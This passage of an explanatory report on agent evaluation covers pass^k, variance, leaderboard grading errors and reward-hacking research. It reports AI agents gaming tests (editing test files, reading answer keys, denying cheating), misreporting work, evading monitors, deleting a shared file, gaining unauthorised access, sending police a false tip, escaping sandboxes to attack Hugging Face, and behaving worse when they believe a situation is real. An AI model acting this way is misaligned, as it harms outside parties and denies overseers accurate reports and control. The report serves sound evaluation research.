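| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard tasks in ORAgentBench | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

Rows with different values of k aren't comparable, because pass^k can only fall as k grows. Within ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by 9 points on average success and 30 points on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly nine tenths of the tasks at least once but only about a ninth every time.

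The two measures also help explain what training changed. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on ThinkingBox, its average success rose. Milletarì and Kundu found no significant change in pass@5 or pass@20, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training therefore seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Of the 104 bank support tasks, the success rate rose on 69 after training but fell on 28.

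An agent can have a low pass^k because it is erratic or because it consistently fails. On one type of decision in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), pass^3 was 0 for 11 of 13 agents because their failures recurred across attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

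With five runs, this measure scores an erratic agent too high. If the agent succeeds at a task half the time, its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly between success and failure.

### How uncertain the average is

Researchers in reinforcement learning had the same trouble with small numbers of runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most papers had used three or five training runs. When they drew small samples from the 100 runs, the median scores varied widely. One algorithm, DER, looked better than another that had outscored it in published results. On another benchmark, several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly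 chosen task.

Fixing the random seeds doesn't solve the problem, since the result may not hold for other seeds and the chosen ones may favour one algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The interquartile mean suits game scores with extreme values but not pass-or-fail verdicts. An agent that passes 80 per cent of its runs would score 1, because all its failures are in the bottom quarter and get dropped.

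For agents, an interval also has to take account of the grouping of runs by task. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

variance = τ² / M + (average of ρ(1 − ρ)) / (M × N)

The first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from chance within a task, so running each task more times shrinks only the second. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

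Spreading the same 400 runs over more tasks would reduce the standard error. If success probabilities are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |

With 20 tasks, the standard error of the average would still be 0.065 even with unlimited runs. But one run per task gives no estimate of pass^2, so a tester who cares about reliability has to give up some precision in the average.

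All this applies to claims about new tasks of the same kind. For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, the first term drops out and more runs are enough. The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval, has a version for each kind of claim. Agarwal and colleagues keep every task and repeatedly draw new samples from its runs. Li and colleagues repeatedly draw whole tasks, each with all 20 of its runs, so their intervals also account for the choice of tasks.

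Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a hard task tends to lower both agents' scores. On bank support, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0.479 to 0.624 after training. The two averages have standard errors of 0.030 and 0.034, but the standard error of the 0.145 gain is only 0.012. Judging by the published figures, that 0.012 reflects only chance variation between runs of the same task, so it supports a claim about these 104 tasks but understates the uncertainty for bank support in general.

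Detecting small gains takes many runs, even on a fixed benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds, a tester needs 9 rounds per agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and 36 rounds for a 1-point gain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that many neighbouring models on agent leaderboards had close to an even chance of being ranked in the right order.

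### Errors that more runs can't remove

If the software that grades and records runs has a fault, extra runs only narrow the interval around a wrong number. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports four errors found in results from two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard. None was visible in the scores. Liu found them by recalculating results from the leaderboards' published records, without running any agents.

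The first concerns ungraded runs. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one for general use (Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database, Generalist trailed by 13 points. τ-bench grades a run only if it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. Generalist often finished with a closing message, but the simulated customer didn't reply with the stop marker, so these runs never formally ended. τ-bench therefore graded only 51 per cent of Generalist's runs, compared with 98 per cent of Tool-Calling's, and HAL stored the rest as failures.

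Liu replayed the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, a weakness of τ-bench that benefits both scaffolds. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 newly passed runs on those tasks contained the required change, but the leaderboard had counted them as failures.

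The second error inflated costs. HAL's logging library recorded some model calls twice, once for the outer function and once for the call inside it, and the program that calculated costs added both. Of 134 runs of the benchmarks, 70 showed exactly double the true usage and 46 showed the right amount. One entry listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. Because the error didn't affect every run, it made some agents look too expensive relative to others.

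The third error put the grader's actions into the agents' transcripts. To work out the correct end state, τ-bench's grader carries out the reference actions in the same environment object that the agent used, which adds them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68 per cent of 2,334 airline transcripts. In 58 transcripts, the agent had called no tools, yet the complete reference solution appeared. A path check on transcripts with this error would count the grader's actions as the agent's.

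The fourth error arises when a tester re-grades old runs with a newer evaluator. τ²-bench supports re-grading to keep old results comparable, but each re-grading is a new measurement.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the evaluator | Reversed 4 of 136 pairs of submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, with no warning about comparability | Flipped 77 of 800 verdicts and moved scores by between −7 and +2.5 points |
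| Telecom | The program misread four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools | Lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points, with warnings but no error |

The banking corrections were right, but they changed the ranking. If a table mixes scores from before and after such a change, the gaps between them reflect differences in the evaluator as well as in the agents.

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices say that costs are overstated unevenly, that Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions from the records. The maintainers haven't recalculated the costs or changed the stored records. As of 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench hadn't replied to Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's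 fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

Liu proposes five checks:

- Publish the share of runs that reached the grader, and count the others as ungraded.
- Count each model call once, and print the ratio between the total with nested calls and the total without them. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting.
- Label every recorded action with its source (agent, simulated user or grader).
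- Name the evaluator version behind each score, publish the changes after a re-grading, and stop a re-grading if too many replayed tool results differ from the originals.
- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable records, where people who never visit the website will find it.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them in other benchmarks, because those have the same kinds of parts, written by different people at different times. The first version of the audit missed 73 graded runs in which the grader's actions were in the middle of the record, and had to be corrected.

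### Reporting success, path and cost together

Suppose the kettle shop tests two agents on 100 requests, with eight runs of each, and the evaluator grades every run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end state | 720 runs (90%) | 672 runs (84%) |
| Revealed another customer's address | 8 runs (1%) | 0 runs |
| Cost per run | $0.20 | $0.25 |

Averaging the success rate with the share of runs free of privacy breaches gives agent A 0.945 and agent B 0.92, so agent A ranks higher despite leaking eight addresses. Counting each run with a breach as a failure changes little, because agent A's success rate would fall only to 89 per cent even if all eight leaks occurred in otherwise correct runs. The weights within a single task pose the same problem.

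Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. To calculate a separate safety score, they multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. This score is still an average, so an agent that does the most severe kind of harm (weight 1) in 1 per cent of runs and an agent with minor violations (weight 0.25) in 4 per cent both score 0.99. They also publish the number of violations at each level of severity, which distinguishes the two agents.

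The shop can do the same. Before testing, it decides which breaches are serious and how many it will tolerate, and it ranks only the agents that stay within that limit. For each agent, it then reports average success and pass^k, with confidence intervals that account for the grouping of runs by task. In separate columns, it reports the share of successful runs that followed the procedure and minor faults such as needless lookups.

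Cost needs no weight either. The useful figure is total spending, including money spent on failures, divided by the number of acceptable runs. That is about $0.22 for agent A (not counting the runs with a leak) and $0.30 for agent B. If two agents are within the limit and one is both cheaper and more successful, the choice is easy. Otherwise the shop has to decide what an extra success is worth, which it can do only if the report gives cost and success separately.

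Agent B's observed breach rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If its 800 runs were independent, seeing no breaches would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If breaches depend almost entirely on the request, eight runs of the same request give little more information than one, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent.

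## Cheating and the limits of simulation

Even a success rate with a narrow interval is misleading if the agent cheated to get it. An agent cheats when it meets the scoring rule by a route that the task's author meant to exclude. Most papers call this reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines that term in almost the same way, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

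Suppose an agent has to fix the bug that made the kettle shop's software approve refunds on day 31. The agent is scored on whether two tests pass, one for day 12 and one for day 31. Agents can pass both tests in very different ways.

| What the agent does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Sets the limit to 29 days by mistake, so the shop now wrongly refuses refunds on day 30 | Error: it attempted the intended repair |
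| Replaces the faulty function with a working one from elsewhere in the shop's code | Legitimate shortcut: the author didn't foresee it but wouldn't object |
| Rewrites the day-31 test so that it expects an approval | Cheating |
| Finds a help page that promises customers 31 days, and changes the test to match | Unclear task: the shop's own documents conflict |

Breaking a rule counts as cheating only if the agent passes because of it. An agent that skips the eligibility check on an eligible order violates the procedure, but skipping the check isn't why it passes.

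The definition's main weakness is that it depends on the task author's intention, which an agent has to guess unless the task states it. If an agent uses a method that the author meant to rule out but didn't mention, the score is still wrong, but the run gives little evidence about whether the agent would disobey a clear instruction.

### An edited test

If the day-31 test is correct, an agent that rewrites it has cheated, because the shop will keep paying late refunds. If the test is wrong, rewriting it may be the right fix. An evaluator therefore needs the task's instructions and the shop's rules as well as the list of changed files. Knowing whether the agent told the user about the edit also helps.

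In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment in which agents could easily edit the test files or hard-code the answers to known test cases. They compared three ways to detect this cheating, each of which misses some cases.

| Method | Good at finding | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests that the agent never sees | Memorised answers | An honest bug fails them too |
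| Detecting edits to test files | Rewritten tests | Memorised answers leave the test files unchanged |
| A judge | Both, if the evidence is in the transcript | It may misread a borderline case |

The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases when checked against human review. Efroni considers both judges and human inspection potentially unreliable, and instead adds loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent uses them. The program can reliably detect the use of those loopholes, but an agent that ignores them may still find others.

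Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### A published answer

Looking up a published answer is harder to classify. A programmer who searched for a known fix to the refund fault would be doing the job well. But if a security exercise is meant to show whether an agent can break into a system, reading someone else's account of the break-in defeats the purpose of the exercise. Even on a benchmark that tests web search, an agent cheats if it finds the benchmark's own answer key.

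*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate a score. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts, one for each combination. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of runs, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating. Excluding them lowers the pass rate to 26.1 per cent. Some models searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the evaluation software's files.

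The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating. They also searched the web less and probed the evaluation's infrastructure more. The results under the basic prompt show how far the benchmark overstated skill, while those under the strict prompt are better evidence of disobedience. A stricter prompt appeared to increase cheating in four models, though with only 23 runs per model and prompt, small increases could be due to chance.

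Instructions can also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round. An agent might take this as permission, so some of these runs resemble the unclear task in the table.

Seeing other agents' work had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent also cheated on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A tester who leaves files from earlier runs in the environment may therefore be measuring copying as well as the agent's own tendency to cheat.

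### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
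|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

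The agent freed up the space, but in a way the task's author presumably meant to rule out. Only the path can show whether the agent had seen that the file was in use, and therefore whether it cheated or made an error. Crossing boundaries is also a broader category than cheating as defined here, because an agent can overstep its authority without getting a better score.

The scenarios run in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent would score 0.8 per cent by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. Numbers this small can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than GPT-6.2 Sol. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

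The rates also depend on the scenarios. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. The 13 models tested took these shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. An agent with few chances to cheat will have a low rate whatever its tendencies, so a rate from one set of scenarios doesn't predict how often the same agent will cheat in real use.

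### Gaps in the environment

A simulated environment leaves out much of the real one, which can make a task easier or harder. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agents try to take over. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest range without help in every completed run. Several features of the test affect what this result means for real companies.

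| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No active defenders | Easier, because nobody notices the intruder and shuts it out |
| Extra starting access, caused by a setup error | Easier, because the agent starts with access it should have had to earn |
| The models' safeguards switched off | Easier than for an attacker using the public version |
| A hardened network with no deliberately planted way in | Harder than a range with planted flaws |

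A tester can correct the setup error and run the test again. Adding defenders takes much more work, because someone has to decide how they would respond to each move. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that its ranges also lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without penalties, an agent that sets off 50 alerts on its way to the target can score the same as one that sets off none. Penalising alerts would make the score depend on the agent's path as well as how far it gets.

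The December result is strong evidence that these models can find and exploit weaknesses in a hardened network when nobody interferes. It doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed against a company that monitors its systems and responds. The missing defenders matter less when comparing models, provided they all start with the same access. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this range.

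### Simulated users

Customers are harder to simulate than databases. The simulated owner of the kettle answers every question, knows the order number and stays until the end. A real customer might send a blurry photograph of the receipt, ask about a second order halfway through, or give up after three questions. An agent that asks ten careful questions could do well in the simulation but lose half its customers when it deals with real ones.

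Simulated users can also be too difficult. The difficult customers in *AgenTest* exposed many faults that straightforward customers rarely exposed. The fault rate an airline should expect depends on its mix of customers, which the simulation can't supply.

Replaying real conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the recording contains no answer if the new agent asks something the original agent didn't. A better test of a simulated user is to have people and the simulator play the same customers with the same agents, then compare success rates, conversation lengths and how often customers leave early. Matching the average success rate isn't enough if the simulator changes which agent does best, as *Lost in Simulation* suggests it may.

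### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it decides that its environment is a simulation. In an early experiment on what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, its researchers told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, so this difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but it is still a reason to worry that tests understate misbehaviour.

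Let q be the share of test runs in which the agent believes it is being tested. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ in those runs and m₂ in the others, then

measured rate = q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₂

Suppose an agent believes it is in a simulation in 70 per cent of test runs, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the runs it believes are real. The measured misbehaviour rate would be 3.7 per cent, but the same agent would misbehave in 10 per cent of runs if it always believed it was in the real world. Reporting the two groups separately would help, but a tester can sort the runs only if the transcript shows what the agent believed, and many transcripts leave out the reasoning that would show it.

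The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, can do direct harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

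Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes follow-up tests on replicas of these situations. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 per cent to between 31 and 33 per cent in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Part of the improvement could come from the newer models recognising that the replicas were tests. In one case, a research model at first believed it was on a simulated internet, then recognised a real company's name and treated the target as off limits.

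### Real coding sessions

Studying real use avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Transluce study of 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. Language-model judges looked for overselling, which means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, and monitor evasion, which means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

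In one case of overselling, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it and said the conversion was complete. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its list of completed work.

The judges marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code straight to production.

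| Source | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The figure of around 2 per cent for each behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sources, each rate is about 1.1 per cent. The difference between the sources' rates could come from different users, tasks, models or working habits, and it shows how much a rate from real use depends on which users are sampled.

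False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. The SWE-chat rate for monitor evasion amounts to about 95 sessions. If the judge wrongly marked 1 per cent of the other sessions as severe, about 49 of those 95 would be false alarms. Zhang and the Docent team refined the judges' instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

Sampled sessions are still much better for estimating frequency than voluntary reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, including 45 that a language model labelled as test tampering. These reports can alert testers to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, but testers can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported.

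To measure how often something already happens among a particular group of users, evaluators can observe real use instead of running a simulation. Real use includes unclear requests, interruptions and half-finished projects that a designer might not think to simulate. It also gives the agent less reason to suspect a test, though the agent may still mistake it for one.

Observation is much weaker than simulation for comparing agents. Each model in the SWE-chat and Transluce data worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and Zhang warns against comparing their rates. A simulation can give every model the same task, repeat it and change one detail at a time. Anthropic could rebuild its four incidents in simulation and test newer models on them, but no company could responsibly repeat the original intrusions. Observation also provides no data on a model that nobody has used yet, and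 a few thousand coding sessions may contain no examples of a rare but disastrous action.

### When a run leaves the environment

A simulated environment is useful partly because the tester can reset it without consequences, which is no longer true if the agent can reach real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on systems outside the company. Park's Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists where each kind occurred.

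| What Claude did | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | Ran calculations on a university's server | Benchmarks including BrowseComp and LABBench2, and in-house evaluations |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder | OSWorld, Odysseys and internal use |
| Worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data | Took an access token from the settings of a local government map site | Humanity's Last Exam and internal use |
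| Got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | Used a free service to shorten addresses that were too long | First found inside the company |

In most of these actions, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as instructed, which Anthropic calls persistence. Some may have produced a correct answer, and a check of the answer alone would have passed those. Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts from July 2026 onwards.

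Some cases don't fit the definition of cheating. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of them if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. But sending the police a false tip is wrong even if the task doesn't forbid it.

In other incidents, cheating led agents outside their test environments. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

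Anthropic considers the impact of its October cases minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. Even a low rate can matter, because Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, and an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs is likely to occur during a large evaluation. Resetting the agent's computer won't undo effects outside it, such as a message sent to the police.

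Many of the evaluations used the live web because finding obscure information is hard to simulate realistically, and because developers have to run public search benchmarks under the same conditions to get comparable scores. Giving the agent a saved copy of the relevant pages would keep it off the live web, but would also remove most of the misleading pages and dead ends that make the search difficult.

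Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says those tools blocked every case it described. This tested the tools only on known cases, and an agent that meets a new restriction may find a workaround they don't recognise.
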